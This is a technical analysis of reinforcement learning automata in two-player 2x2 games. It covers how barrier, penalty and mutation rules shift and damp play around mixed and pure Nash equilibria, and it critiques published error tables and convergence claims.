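As with barriers, the stationary point lies near the equilibrium but not at it. Bauer, Broom and Alonso prove that no action at this point can beat the player's average payoff by M or more, so any limit of such points as M goes to zero is a Nash equilibrium. *Strictly Dominated Strategies in the Replicator-Mutator Dynamics* reports a similar result that rules out strictly dominated actions, which do worse than some other action whatever the opponent does.

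The equilibrium that the points approach could still depend on c, and a player could by luck set c to its own equilibrium probability and benefit. The 2019 paper therefore defines a mutation limit as an equilibrium, or a connected set of equilibria, that stationary points approach for every choice of c. The set is necessary when, for example, a player has two identical actions, because the equilibrium then fixes only their combined probability and c determines how the player divides it. The paper proves that every game with smooth payoffs has at least one mutation limit.

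The paper calls a mutation limit attracting if the stationary points near it are stable whenever M is small enough. The mixed equilibrium is attracting in ordinary matching pennies but not in the coordination game. The paper also notes that weak mutation takes a long time to damp a cycle, so researchers running a short field study could mistake a shrinking cycle for a permanent one. The barrier run at p_max = 0.999 and θ = 0.0001 could be misread in much the same way.

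### Mutation-bias learning

Bauer and colleagues turned this equation back into a learning rule. Their mutation-bias learning adds the mutation term to Cross's rule in every round, whichever action the player took and whatever it earned. For a payoff u:

- after action 1: p becomes p + θu(1 − p) + θM(c − p)
- after action 2: p becomes p − θup + θM(c − p)

With θ = 0.1, M = 0.05 and c = 0.5, a full reward for action 1 moves p from 0.6 to 0.6395, and a payoff of zero moves it to 0.5995. Payoffs may exceed one if they are bounded and nonnegative and θ is small enough. Unlike with barriers, a player can add a constant to remove negative payoffs without moving the stationary point.

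Penalties, barriers and mutation all hold the players near the mixed equilibrium by pulling their probabilities towards one half. The table gives the first-order offsets in the two test games and the rate per unit of τ at which a displacement shrinks, with c = 0.5 for mutation.

| Rule | Running game: offset in p, q | Rate | General-sum game: offset in p, q | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | −1.27ε, +0.34ε | 1.31ε | −2.11ε, −2.67ε | 1.46ε |
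| Barriers | −1.30p_min, +0.34p_min | 1.32p_min | −1.22p_min, −2.33p_min | 1.04p_min |
| Mutation | −1.29M, +0.34M | 1.31M | −1.67M, −2.50M | 1.25M |

In the general-sum game, barriers seem more accurate than penalties, but they also damp the cycling more slowly. When the three parameters are set so that displacements shrink equally fast, the root-mean-square errors of the rules differ by less than 10 per cent. Barriers therefore have no real advantage in accuracy on these two games, and the choice between the rules depends on other factors, such as whether the payoffs have a natural zero.

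The guarantees for mutation-bias learning extend beyond 2x2 games. The mutation term works like a payoff bonus of Mc/x for an action that the player uses with probability x and to which mutation assigns share c, so the bonus grows as the action becomes rare. In a zero-sum game, the ordinary payoffs neither draw two different strategy pairs together nor drive them apart, so the bonus draws them together. Bauer and colleagues use this to prove that, for any number of actions and any positive M, the average motion converges to a single stationary point from every starting point. Their proof also covers "stable" games, a wider class that includes zero-sum games.

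They compared the rule with three more elaborate ones: their own variant that keeps a running value for each action, and two existing methods, frequency-adjusted Q-learning and WoLF-PHC. In their matching-pennies game, all four approached the equilibrium from ten starting points. Mutation-bias learning was the slowest, needing about 500,000 rounds, and the others were 1.2 to 2 times as fast.

The ranking changed in versions of rock-paper-scissors with more actions. With three actions all four still converged, but with nine only mutation-bias learning did. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that the other three might converge with different learning rates, but there is no theory for choosing those rates. For 2x2 games, the comparison supports preferring mutation-bias learning for its predictability but not for its speed.

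Mutation failed in a three-player version of matching pennies, where all four rules ended up in what looked like a permanent cycle. The first player wins by matching the second, the second by matching the third, and the third by choosing differently from the first. Without mutation, the average motion in this game spirals outwards. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, displacements from the centre grow at a rate of 0.25, so M would have to exceed 0.25 to hold the players there. Bauer and colleagues used 0.05. A weak pull is enough in two-player matching pennies only because the average motion there, without mutation, spirals neither in nor out.

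A larger M damps the cycling faster but moves the stationary point further from the equilibrium. Bauer and colleagues suggest starting with a large M and reducing it during play. They also conjecture that each player could keep M slightly below the amount it could currently gain by switching to its best action. They have not tested either idea. For the second, a player that sees only its own payoffs would have to estimate that gain from the few rounds in which it tries the other action.

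## What the learning rate controls

The learning rate θ does not affect where the barrier rule settles on average, because it only multiplies the expected increment. Yazidi and colleagues nevertheless write that a larger θ causes more steady-state error "as specified in Theorem 1", their theorem about the stationary point, and Hassan and colleagues repeat the remark. A larger θ does increase the error, but by adding scatter around the stationary point, not by shifting it. Linearising the motion shows how large the scatter is and how long the players take to reach the stationary point.

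### Turning and shrinking

Let u and v be small displacements of p and q from the stationary point. Write g for p_opt(1 − p_opt) and h for q_opt(1 − q_opt), which are 0.244 and 0.194 in the running game. With the partial derivatives at the mixed equilibrium, displacements in a zero-sum game follow

- du/dτ = −2p_min·V·u + gL·v
- dv/dτ = −hL·u − 2p_min(1 − V)·v

These equations omit a factor of 1 − 2p_min on the two cross terms. The factor slows the turning by 2 per cent at p_min = 0.01. The trace is −2p_min, because V and 1 − V sum to one. The eigenvalues are therefore −p_min ± iL√(gh), apart from a tiny correction to the imaginary part.

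The imaginary part of the eigenvalues sets how fast the strategies circle the equilibrium. One turn takes 2π/(L√(gh)) units of τ, or 30.4/θ rounds in the running game. In the game that Hassan and colleagues tested, which has smaller payoff differences, a turn takes about 77/θ rounds. The real part sets how fast the distance to the equilibrium shrinks, which is by a factor of e every 1/p_min units of τ, or 1/(θp_min) rounds.

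If p_min stays fixed, changing the learning rate θ changes the speed of the average spiral but not its shape. At p_min = 0.01, the players' strategies make about 3.3 turns while the displacement shrinks by a factor of e. At p_min = 0.001, they make about 33.

In the running game, damping at the stationary point is slightly stronger, at 1.32p_min, so the displacement shrinks in about a quarter less time than this formula gives. At θ = 0.00001 and p_min = 0.01, the formula gives 10 million rounds and the corrected figure is 7.6 million. Players who start at p = q = 0.5 need about 25 million rounds to bring the displacement down to the size of the random scatter, so the published run of 30 million rounds at these settings was just long enough.

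### The scatter that remains

With θ fixed, the random steps push the players away from the equilibrium and the barriers pull them back, and the balance between the two determines how far they stray. A convenient measure of this distance is R = u²/g + v²/h. For small displacements, R is twice the difference between H's peak and its current value, so rotation around the equilibrium does not change R.

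The balance takes four steps:

1. Near the equilibrium the random steps lower H by θ²/2 per round, as under the plain rule, so R grows by θ² per round.
2. Over a full turn, u²/g and v²/h have the same average, R/2. The damping terms then remove 2p_min·R per unit of τ, or 2θp_min·R per round.
3. Growth and removal balance when R averages θ/(2p_min).
4. Half of this belongs to each player, so the long-run variance of p is θg/(4p_min), or θ·p_opt(1 − p_opt)/(4p_min), and that of q is θ·q_opt(1 − q_opt)/(4p_min).

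The payoffs affect this formula only through the position of the equilibrium. When payoff differences are small, the players' strategies circle the equilibrium slowly, but to this approximation they spread no more widely around it. With the stronger damping of the running example, the variance is smaller by a factor of 1.32 and the standard deviation is 13 per cent smaller.

In the reward-penalty rule L_R-εP, ε takes the place of p_min. The rule's damping terms also add up to −2ε, and its penalty steps are too small to add noticeable noise. The mutation strength M has the same role in mutation-bias learning. Graded payoffs reduce the noise. With them, R in the running game would grow by only about 0.64θ² per round, and the standard deviation would be a fifth smaller.

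Realpe-Gomez and colleagues used the same method, a linearised motion with Gaussian noise added, for two learners in Hawk–Dove, a 2x2 game in which aggression is the best choice only against a mild opponent. Its mixed equilibrium is a saddle, and their predictions of how long the learners would take to leave it agreed well with simulations. When they made the learners forget old payoffs fast enough, the equilibrium became stable and play fluctuated around it without locking in. Forgetting adds the same negative amount to both diagonal entries of the Jacobian, as mutation does.

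The table applies the simple formulas to the settings of the published runs on the running game.

| θ | p_min | Rounds for one turn | Rounds to shrink by a factor of e | Standard deviation of p | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 100,000 | 0.78 | average of 1,000 runs |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 30,000 | 1 million | 0.25 | table of errors |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 30,000 | 100,000 | 0.078 | table of errors |
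| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 300,000 | 10 million | 0.078 | table of errors |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 300,000 | 1 million | 0.025 | table of errors |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 3 million | 10 million | 0.008 | single run |

The first row is impossible because a quantity between zero and one with mean 0.579 has a standard deviation of at most 0.49, which it reaches only if it is always zero or one. In the formula, the variance is a fraction θ/(4p_min) of its maximum, so the formula makes sense only if θ is well below 4p_min.

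The values in the second row are possible, but the linear estimate that gives them is not believable. At θ = p_min the formula gives q a standard deviation of 0.22, while q_opt is only 0.26 away from one. Displacements that large take the players into regions where the motion is very different from its linear approximation. In the last row the nearest edge is about 38 standard deviations away, so the estimate should be good.

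Each reward shrinks the influence of all earlier rewards by a factor of 1 − θ, so a strategy mainly reflects the last 1/θ or so rewards. A player at the barrier tries its neglected action in a fraction p_min of rounds, or on the order of p_min/θ times over that span, which is why the ratio of p_min to θ matters so much. In the last row of the table, the player makes about a thousand such trials, enough to notice that the neglected action has become the better one. In the second row, it makes only one or two.

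### What the published errors measure

In the published table for the running game, the error is 0.0022 at θ = 0.001 and p_min = 0.001. Under the formula, the typical displacement of p is about 0.2 in any one round. These figures can both be right because the published one is the error of an average over the last 500,000 rounds.

To see how much such averaging hides, take a window of N rounds after the players have settled. B's probability q has to stay between zero and one, so its net change over the window is small. Its drift per round is −θhL times the displacement of p. Summed over the window, this drift must nearly cancel the sum of the random steps in q, whose standard deviation is θ√(N(1 − V)h). Dividing one by the other, the average displacement of p has a standard deviation of

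√((1 − V)/(hN))/L.

This expression does not depend on θ or p_min. For the running game it equals 1.7/√N, and the corresponding value for q is 1.5/√N. For N = 500,000 rounds, these are 0.0024 and 0.0021.

The estimate assumes the window covers many turns. At θ = 0.0001 it covers only about one and a half, and the error of the average can be nearly twice as large.

So the averages should lie within a few thousandths of the stationary point whichever learning rate the players use. As expected, all twenty errors in the table are within about 0.002 of the offset predicted from the stationary point. The two columns hardly differ, although a learning rate ten times larger should make the strategies themselves scatter about three times as widely. The errors are closer to the prediction than those of single runs should usually be. Each entry may combine several runs, but neither barrier paper reports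 this.

The table is a misleading guide to choosing settings because a smaller error can come with more variation in p. At θ = 0.001, lowering p_min from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the published error from 0.0093 to 0.0022 but raises the standard deviation of p from about 0.07 to roughly 0.2. With the lower p_min, a jammer might favour one channel for ten thousand rounds and then the other for ten thousand more, and its long-run average would still be close to 0.579.

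Averaging over many runs also hides the scatter. Yazidi and colleagues plot the mean of 1,000 runs with p_max = 0.999 and see a smooth spiral into the equilibrium. Averaging 1,000 independent runs divides the scatter by about 32, so the plot would look smooth even if every run spent its time near the edges. Yazidi and colleagues also compare this plot with one of a single run at θ = 0.00001 to show the trade-off between error and speed, but the two plots differ in the number of runs and p_max as well as in θ.

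The scatter is not visible in A's payoffs either, because the scatter in p and the scatter in q are nearly uncorrelated, so A's long-run share of wins stays near V. The scatter would lower that share only against an opponent that knew p in each round and played its best reply. Such an opponent would cut A's chance of winning by 0.7u when p is too high by u, and by 0.25u when p is too low by u. With a standard deviation of 0.07, the average loss is about 0.026, or about 26 extra defeats in a thousand rounds.

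To allow for the scatter, Bauer and colleagues count the rounds until the pair of learners stays within twice its residual distance, which does not vanish because the process is random. By this measure, they reported 500,000 rounds for mutation-bias learning in matching pennies.

### Which limit comes first

The convergence theorems in both barrier papers let θ and p_min approach zero without specifying which limit is taken first, and the result depends on that order.

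The theorems hold if θ goes to zero first, with p_min fixed, and p_min shrinks afterward. The first limit makes the variance θg/(4p_min) vanish, and the second removes the offset.

If p_min goes to zero first, the variance grows until the formula stops applying, and play concentrates near pure strategy pairs, as Chasparis found.

Near the corner (1, 1), B would gain by switching to action 2 but tries it only once in 1/p_min rounds. If that trial earns a reward, the probability of action 2 jumps to about θ, then either shrinks again or grows until action 2 takes over. If the usual action is rewarded with probability r and the rare one with probability s, the chance that the rare action then takes over is roughly 1 − e^(−c), where c is the positive solution of rc = s(1 − e^(−c)). This estimate treats the rare action's probability as a population that gains a member of size θ with each reward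 and otherwise decays.

The pair goes round the four corners in the order of the best responses, and its average stay at a corner is 1/(p_min·r·c) rounds:

| Corner (p, q) | Player that switches | r | s | Average stay in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.57/p_min |
| (1, 0) | A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.12/p_min |
| (0, 0) | B | 0.1 | 0.65 | 1.54/p_min |
| (0, 1) | A | 0.35 | 0.6 | 2.39/p_min |

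When the corners are weighted by these times, p averages 0.41 and q averages 0.60, whereas the mixed equilibrium is at 0.58 and 0.74. So with the limits in the wrong order, the players are nearly always close to a pure strategy, and even their long-run averages differ from the equilibrium. The calculation assumes that p_min is far smaller than θ, but no published settings for this game make the gap that large. At θ = 0.01 and p_min = 0.001, the players spend about as long at a corner as they do moving to the next one, so their behavior is somewhere between the two limiting cases.

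θ and p_min can also go to zero together. The scatter disappears only if θ shrinks faster than p_min, and it stays below the offset only if θ shrinks at least as fast as p_min³. In the running game, the offset in p is 1.30p_min and the standard deviation, with the stronger damping, is 0.215√(θ/p_min), so the offset is larger only if θ is below about 37p_min³. At p_min = 0.01, this limit is θ = 0.000037. No setting in the published tables for this game meets it, but the single run at θ = 0.00001 does.

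### The price of accuracy

Suppose the players want p to be within a typical distance δ of p_opt in nearly every round, not just on average. The offset is proportional to p_min, so p_min can be at most of order δ. The scatter is proportional to √(θ/p_min), so θ can be at most of order δ²p_min, or δ³. The best p_min for a given learning rate is therefore of order θ^(1/3). The time to settle is of order 1/(θp_min), or δ^(−4) rounds, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many rounds.

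The constants for the running game come from minimising the settling time, subject to the squared offset and the variance of p summing to δ². At the minimum, each equals δ²/2.

| Typical error δ | p_min | θ | Rounds to shrink by a factor of e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.00074 | 38,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.011 | 0.000047 | 1.5 million |
| 0.01 | 0.0054 | 0.0000059 | 24 million |
| 0.005 | 0.0027 | 0.00000074 | 380 million |

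A run needs several times the number in the last column, depending on where it starts. By contrast, the average of p over a long window of N rounds has a random error of 1.7/√N, so once the players have settled, the average could come within 0.01 of the stationary point after about 30,000 rounds.

This is only an estimate, because it linearises the motion and treats the noise as if it had the same size everywhere. The guarantees behind the barrier rule hold for a fixed p_min, with constants that may grow as p_min shrinks, and a proof would have to control those constants while both parameters change. The estimate is also too pessimistic when p_opt and q_opt are both one half. The offset is then zero, so p_min can stay large and accuracy δ takes only about δ^(−2) rounds. Players who do not know the payoffs cannot tell whether they are in such a game.

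The same balance appears in a proof for a related rule. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) studies zero-sum games in which each player sees only its own action and payoff. The players give each action a bonus proportional to one over its probability, the same form of bonus that mutation provides. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bonus shrinks with the number of rounds t as t^(−1/4), and the step size shrinks as the cube of that, t^(−3/4). With high probability, the amount the players could gain by switching to their best replies is then of order t^(−1/4) in every round, again up to a logarithmic factor. In a 2x2 game with a mixed equilibrium, that gain is proportional to the errors in p and q, so reducing the errors to δ takes about δ^(−4) rounds.

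Unlike the automata, their rule divides each payoff by the probability of the action that earned it. The exponents still agree, and this is not a coincidence. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Harder Path* that players who cannot see each other's actions cannot guarantee a faster rate, even in 2x2 games.

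## How games with pure equilibria differ

Learning a mixed equilibrium accurately takes a long time because the payoffs don't keep the players there, and the artificial pull toward it is weak. At a strict pure equilibrium, where each player would earn less by switching, the payoffs do keep the players there.

The eigenvalues at a corner are the players' gains from switching, so at a strict equilibrium both are negative and equal in size to the payoff gaps. The dominance-type game D1 = (0.6, 0.8; 0.35, 0.9), for example, has its equilibrium at (1, 1). Switching alone would cut A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.35 and B's from 0.4 to 0.2, so the eigenvalues are −0.25 and −0.2. A's distance from the corner shrinks on average by a factor of e every 4/θ rounds, and B's every 5/θ rounds. At θ = 0.001 that is 4,000 and 5,000 rounds. In the running game with barriers at p_min = 0.01, the same reduction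 takes on the order of 100,000 rounds.

Because the eigenvalues are real, the players' strategies don't circle, though they may change direction once. In D1, A's first action is better only when q exceeds 0.2857, so p falls at first if q starts below that. But B's first action is better whatever A does, so q keeps rising and soon passes 0.2857, after which p rises too.

### Locking in to the right corner

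Players using reward-inaction do not stay at a mixed equilibrium because the probability of a rarely played action goes to zero. Near a strict pure equilibrium, the probability of a rarely played action also goes to zero, but that action is the worse one, so the players end up exactly at the equilibrium, with no offset or scatter. The algorithm needs no parameter besides θ.

Lakshmivarahan and Narendra studied two learning algorithms for zero-sum games in their 1981 paper, *Learning Algorithms for Two-Person Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information*. They showed that if a game has optimal pure strategies, the players converge to them under both algorithms with a probability as close to one as desired.

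That probability falls short of one because chance can eliminate the better action first, most often when the payoff gap is small. In D2 = (0.7, 0.9; 0.6, 0.8), the second pure game that Yazidi and colleagues simulated, A's first action is always better by 0.1 and B's first action is always better by 0.2. If both players start at one half and p is treated as a random walk with small steps, the chance that A locks in its worse action is roughly 1/(1 + e^(0.14/θ)). This is about one in five at θ = 0.1 and one in a million at θ = 0.01. Because the exponent contains 1/θ, a moderately small learning rate makes this error rare, whereas at a mixed equilibrium the number of rounds needed grows as a large power of the accuracy required.

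### Which stationary points attract

Sastry, Phansalkar and Thathachar (1994), in *Decentralized Learning of Nash Equilibria in Multi-Person Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information*, extended the analysis to any number of players and actions and to payoffs that need not sum to a constant. Each player uses reward-inaction, and the paper studies the differential equation that describes the players' strategies in the limit as θ goes to zero. Every corner and every Nash equilibrium is a stationary point of this equation. Strict pure equilibria are asymptotically stable, and stationary points that are not equilibria are unstable.

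In a 2x2 game, the signs of the eigenvalues at the corner lead to the same conclusion. If a player is indifferent at the corner, that player's eigenvalue is zero and the first-order test is inconclusive, so the result requires a strict equilibrium. The result also doesn't cover mixed equilibria, because the trace of the Jacobian is zero at those points under the plain rule.

The 1994 paper goes further for games with a common payoff, in which all players receive the same reward. Let F(p, q) be the expected common payoff in a 2x2 game. A's advantage from its first action is then the slope of F in the p direction, and B's is the slope in the q direction. The average motion therefore changes F at the rate

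p(1 − p)(∂F/∂p)² + q(1 − q)(∂F/∂q)²,

which is never negative. A pair that climbs all the time can't go round in a loop. It moves to a stationary point, and from inside the square this is a Nash equilibrium.

The pure equilibrium that the players reach need not be the best one. Suppose both players win with probability 0.9 if both choose action 1, with probability 0.5 if both choose action 2, and never otherwise. If p and q are the players' probabilities of choosing action 1, the mixed equilibrium is at p = q = 0.357. Players who start at p = q = 0.3 drift to (0, 0) and win half the time, although they could win 90 per cent of rounds at (1, 1).

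### Corners that are not equilibria

A run can end at a corner that is not a Nash equilibrium, even though that corner is unstable in the differential equation, because every corner is absorbing under the plain rule.

*Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* (Chasparis, 2017) proves that lock-in also occurs outside the running game. Under Cross's rule without trembles, with a constant step and strictly positive payoffs, the players of any finite game eventually repeat one combination of actions forever, with probability one. According to the paper, convergence to a combination that is not a Nash equilibrium can't be ruled out while the step stays constant, and a decreasing step behaves differently. In a 2x2 game with a strict equilibrium, a small θ makes lock-in on a non-equilibrium combination unlikely from most starting points, but not from those close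 to the wrong edge.

Trembles or barriers let the players leave a corner. In D1, suppose A has settled on action 2 and B on action 1. A wins 35 per cent of rounds and would win 60 per cent with action 1. These win probabilities are the same as in the running game, so the takeover estimate used there gives an average stay at this corner of 2.39/p_min rounds if p_min is far smaller than θ. The players would leave the equilibrium only if A's worse action took over from its better one. By a similar random-walk estimate, the chance of this after a single rewarded trial is about e^(−1.1/θ), or less than one in 10⁴⁰ at θ = 0.01. So the players leave corners that are not equilibria fairly quickly and stay at the equilibrium almost indefinitely. In a matching-pennies game no corner is an equilibrium, so the players keep moving.

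### What barriers cost

Barriers keep players from reaching a pure equilibrium exactly. Let x be A's distance from its equilibrium strategy, a its payoff at the equilibrium and g the payoff gap, meaning what A would lose by switching. The payoffs reduce x at a rate of about gx, and the barrier increases it at a rate of about p_min·a. The two balance at

x = p_min × a/g.

In D1 the formula gives offsets of 0.6/0.25 = 2.4 times p_min for A and 0.4/0.2 = 2 times p_min for B. In D2, where A has a larger payoff and a smaller gap, A's offset is 7 times p_min and B's is 1.5 times. Hassan and colleagues used a general-sum game with R = (0.7, 0.9; 0.6, 0.8) and C = (0.6, 0.8; 0.8, 0.9), whose equilibrium is at (1, 0). The offsets in that game are 9 times p_min for A and 4 times for B. At p_min = 0.01 the formula puts the stationary point at (0.91, 0.04), and the full equations put it at (0.918, 0.041).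 Hassan and colleagues report (0.917, 0.040) from the differential equation and (0.916, 0.041) from an average of 1,000 simulated runs.

The published errors also agree with the predictions below, which come from the full equations and again use the root-mean-square error. The learning rates are 0.001 and 0.0001 for D1 and D2, and 0.0001 and 0.00001 for the general-sum game.

| Game | p_max | Predicted error | Published, larger θ | Published, smaller θ |
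|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.999 | 0.0022 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| D1 | 0.990 | 0.0220 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| D2 | 0.999 | 0.0050 | 0.0062 | 0.0048 |
| D2 | 0.990 | 0.0479 | 0.0483 | 0.0451 |
| General-sum | 0.998 | 0.0137 | 0.0140 | 0.0137 |
| General-sum | 0.990 | 0.0648 | 0.0657 | 0.0651 |

Yazidi and colleagues call D2 the harder game because it has larger errors and slower convergence, which they attribute to its payoffs being close together. Both effects follow from A's gap, which is 0.1 in D2 and 0.25 in D1, so near the equilibrium A approaches its resting point 2.5 times more slowly in D2.

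A does not lose much more with the larger offset. Its loss per round from playing the worse action is gx, which equals p_min·a whatever the gap. At p_min = 0.01, A plays the worse action in 6.6 per cent of rounds in D2 and 2.4 per cent in D1, but loses only about seven wins per thousand rounds in D2 and six in D1.

The scatter is also much smaller than at a mixed equilibrium. To a first approximation, the variance of p is θ·p_min·a·a'/(2g²), where a' is the payoff of the neglected action. For A in D1, at θ = 0.001 and p_min = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.004, while the simple formula for the running game gives 0.078 at the same settings. Lowering p_min increases the scatter around a mixed equilibrium, but it reduces both the offset and the scatter around a pure one. If the players knew that their game had a strict pure equilibrium and that its payoffs would never change, they would do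 best without a barrier.

A barrier is worth keeping because payoffs may change, and it makes players continue testing the neglected action. Both barrier papers mention this advantage but don't say how to set θ and p_min for a changing game.

The stability proofs in the two papers are more reliable when the equilibrium is pure than when it is mixed. With a pure equilibrium, the payoff gaps provide the damping, so the p_min terms that the proofs drop are only small corrections.

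Penalties and mutation also shift a pure equilibrium. Under the reward-penalty rule, the chance of a penalty replaces the payoff in the formula, so the offset is ε(1 − a)/g. Under mutation-bias learning, it is M(1 − c)/g, where c is the share of mutants that take the equilibrium action. The table gives the first-order offsets of A and B as multiples of p_min, ε or M, with c = 0.5.

| Rule | D1 | D2 | General-sum game |
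|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 2.4, 2.0 | 7.0, 1.5 | 9.0, 4.0 |
| Penalties | 1.6, 3.0 | 3.0, 3.5 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| Mutation | 2.0, 2.5 | 5.0, 2.5 | 5.0, 2.5 |

The three rules produced similar offsets in the two mixed test games, but in games with pure equilibria the offsets can differ by a factor of nine. In the general-sum game both players win at least 80 per cent of rounds at the equilibrium, so penalties have little effect on them. The penalty step still has to be small, because with equal steps for reward and penalty, two players in D1 settle near (0.58, 0.63), far from the equilibrium at (1, 1).

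### Coordination games

In a coordination game, the payoffs keep the players at either of two pure equilibria and move them away from the mixed one. Hassan and colleagues tested this with C = (0.3, 0.2; 0.1, 0.2) and a matrix R printed as (0.3, 0.1; 0.2, 0.3). The last entry of R must be a misprint for 0.2, because 0.3 would make A's offset at (0, 0) 1.5 times p_min, while the reported stationary points have an offset of twice p_min for both players. With 0.2 the game is symmetric. Both players win 30 per cent of rounds at (1, 1) and 20 per cent at (0, 0), and the mixed equilibrium is at (0.5, 0.5).

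The equations for this game can be solved by hand. Apart from the mixed equilibrium, the stationary points have p = q and satisfy p(1 − p) = p_min(p + 2). At p_min = 0.001 the solutions are 0.00201 and 0.99699, as Hassan and colleagues report. When p_min exceeds about 0.101 there are no solutions, so both pure resting points disappear and the barriers hold the players at (0.5, 0.5), where each wins 20 per cent of rounds. A barrier that is too strong can therefore eliminate the better equilibrium, as can too strong a reaction to penalties. In the coordination game with win probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the mixed equilibrium becomes stable once p_min exceeds about 0.19.

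Hassan and colleagues plotted nine runs of a million rounds each, with random starting points, p_max = 0.99 and θ = 0.0001. Each run ended near one of the two pure equilibria, usually the one closer to its start. Under the plain rule, pairs above the line p + q = 1 drift on average towards (1, 1), and pairs below it drift towards (0, 0).

From (0.5, 0.5), about half of the runs went each way. The average motion is zero there, so the first random steps decide the outcome and the drift then amplifies them. The eigenvalue that drives the players away from the mixed equilibrium is 0.05, so at θ = 0.0001 a displacement takes 200,000 rounds to grow by a factor of e. The initial displacement due to chance is less than 0.01, so a typical run needs most of a million rounds to get near a corner. Chance also matters close to the dividing line, where a pair that starts at p = q = 0.505 should still end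 up at (0, 0) in about one run in six.

The published error table for this game shows which equilibrium each run reached. With p_max = 0.990, the stationary points lie 0.031 from (1, 1) and 0.021 from (0, 0) in each coordinate. The errors are 0.0308 at θ = 0.0001 and 0.0206 at θ = 0.00001, so the first run evidently settled near (1, 1) and the second near (0, 0). All twelve nonzero errors are within 0.0003 of one of these two distances, eight for (1, 1) and four for (0, 0). Averages over several runs would mostly have fallen between the two distances, so each entry is probably from a single run.

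The other eight entries, at p_max = 0.995 and above for the larger θ and 0.997 and above for the smaller, are exactly zero. Hassan and colleagues attribute them to lock-in despite the barriers, caused by the limited accuracy of the machine and its random number generator, but that doesn't explain them. No update can carry a probability past p_max, so even a strategy frozen by rounding would miss the equilibrium by at least p_min, which ranges from 0.001 to 0.005 for these entries. A player at the barrier also keeps trying the other action in a fraction p_min of rounds, and some of those trials earn rewards. The zeros more likely come from the simulation code or the way it computed the error.

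### Which equilibrium wins in the long run

Hassan and colleagues would like to steer their automata towards the better of two equilibria, but leave this for future work. Over very long times, trembles may steer play towards the worse one. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* gives a Stag Hunt as an example. Each player earns 5 if both choose A and 4 if both choose B. If they differ, the one who chose A earns 1 and the other earns 3. Both would prefer (A, A), but B is the safer choice, and the paper notes that play may end up at (B, B).

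Chasparis (2017) gives a method for predicting which pure Nash equilibrium the players will favor. Its theorem on coordination games applies when one player's best response never makes another worse off. In these games, play concentrates on pure Nash equilibria as the trembles and the step size go to zero. The method assigns each switch on the way to an equilibrium a resistance, equal to the inverse of the payoff the switching player receives, and adds these up. In the Stag Hunt, the total is 1.4 for (A, A) and 0.83 for (B, B), so the players spend nearly all their time at (B, B), where each earns 4 instead of the 5 they would earn at (A, A).

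The lemma behind these resistances is wrong, although the prediction is still correct. The lemma equates the probability that a player switches to a new action with the probability that the player repeats it in every round after first trying it. For small θ, the second probability is tiny even if the new action has a higher payoff. But a player can also switch to a better action gradually, while still using the old one in many rounds, and the probability of this does not vanish as θ shrinks. Only switches to a worse action become very unlikely. To leave (A, A), a player must learn to prefer a payoff of 3 to one of 5, and to leave (B, B), a payoff of 1 to one of 4. The second is much less likely, so the predicted outcome is still (B, B).

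*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025) changes the rule to improve the outcome by giving each player an aspiration level, a slowly updated average of its payoffs. A payoff below that level reinforces the action less than it otherwise would. For small steps and small measurement noise, play concentrates on the pure Nash equilibria of every weakly acyclic game with positive payoffs. A game is weakly acyclic if, from any combination of actions, the players can reach a pure equilibrium by switching one at a time, with each switch improving the switching player's payoff. Every 2x2 game of dominance or coordination type is weakly acyclic, but no game of matching-pennies type is. The paper also derives conditions under which the players reach the equilibrium that is best for both. In the Stag Hunt, a strong aspiration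 effect means that the first step away from either equilibrium earns almost no reinforcement, and (A, A) is then harder to leave because it has the higher payoff.

The table compares the kinds of equilibrium in 2x2 games. The entries for matching-pennies games assume a zero-sum game.

| | Strict pure equilibrium | Mixed, matching-pennies type | Mixed, coordination type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues, plain rule | minus the two payoff gaps | purely imaginary | one positive, one negative |
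| Eigenvalues, small barriers | almost unchanged | real parts of about −p_min | one still positive |
| Rounds for a displacement to shrink by a factor of e | 1/(θ × payoff gap) | about 1/(θp_min) with barriers, never without | grows in one direction |
| Offset from barriers | p_min × payoff/gap | proportional to p_min, zero if both probabilities are one half | irrelevant, because players leave |
| Effect of noise | fades near the corner; variance proportional to θp_min with barriers | drives players outwards; variance proportional to θ/p_min with barriers | helps decide which pure equilibrium they reach |
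| Suitable rule | plain reward-inaction with small θ, or barriers if payoffs may change | barriers, penalties or mutation, with θ much smaller than p_min, ε or M | plain reward-inaction or weak barriers, to reach a pure equilibrium |

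## Steps that shrink as experience accumulates

Every rule so far changes a probability by the same amount in the millionth round as in the first, if p and the reward are the same. The randomness of play therefore never fades, and it keeps pushing the probabilities outward at a mixed equilibrium. People, by contrast, tend to change their behavior a lot at first and little later on. Economists built this pattern into a learning rule that has no fixed learning rate.

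### Accumulated payoffs as probabilities

In *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, Roth and Erev (1995) wanted a simple rule to explain how subjects behaved in laboratory bargaining and market games. They wanted it to reflect what psychologists had repeatedly found, that people repeat choices that have worked well and that they learn quickly at first and then more slowly.

In their basic rule, A keeps a positive score for each action and plays action 1 with probability p = s1/S, where s1 is the score of action 1 and S is the sum of both scores. After the round, A adds its payoff to the score of the action it took and leaves the other score unchanged. Payoffs have to be positive, or a score could fall below zero.

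If A takes action 1 and earns u, the new probability is (s1 + u)/(S + u), which is the same as

p + [u/(S + u)](1 − p).

This is Cross's rule with 1/(S + u) in place of θ. In the running game A earns about 0.495 a round near the equilibrium, so S is about 495 after a thousand rounds. The learning rate is then about 0.002, and it falls to about 0.000002 after a million rounds. Roth and Erev made the starting scores add up to 10, about the size of the payoffs in their games, and found that a total of 100 made early learning slower.

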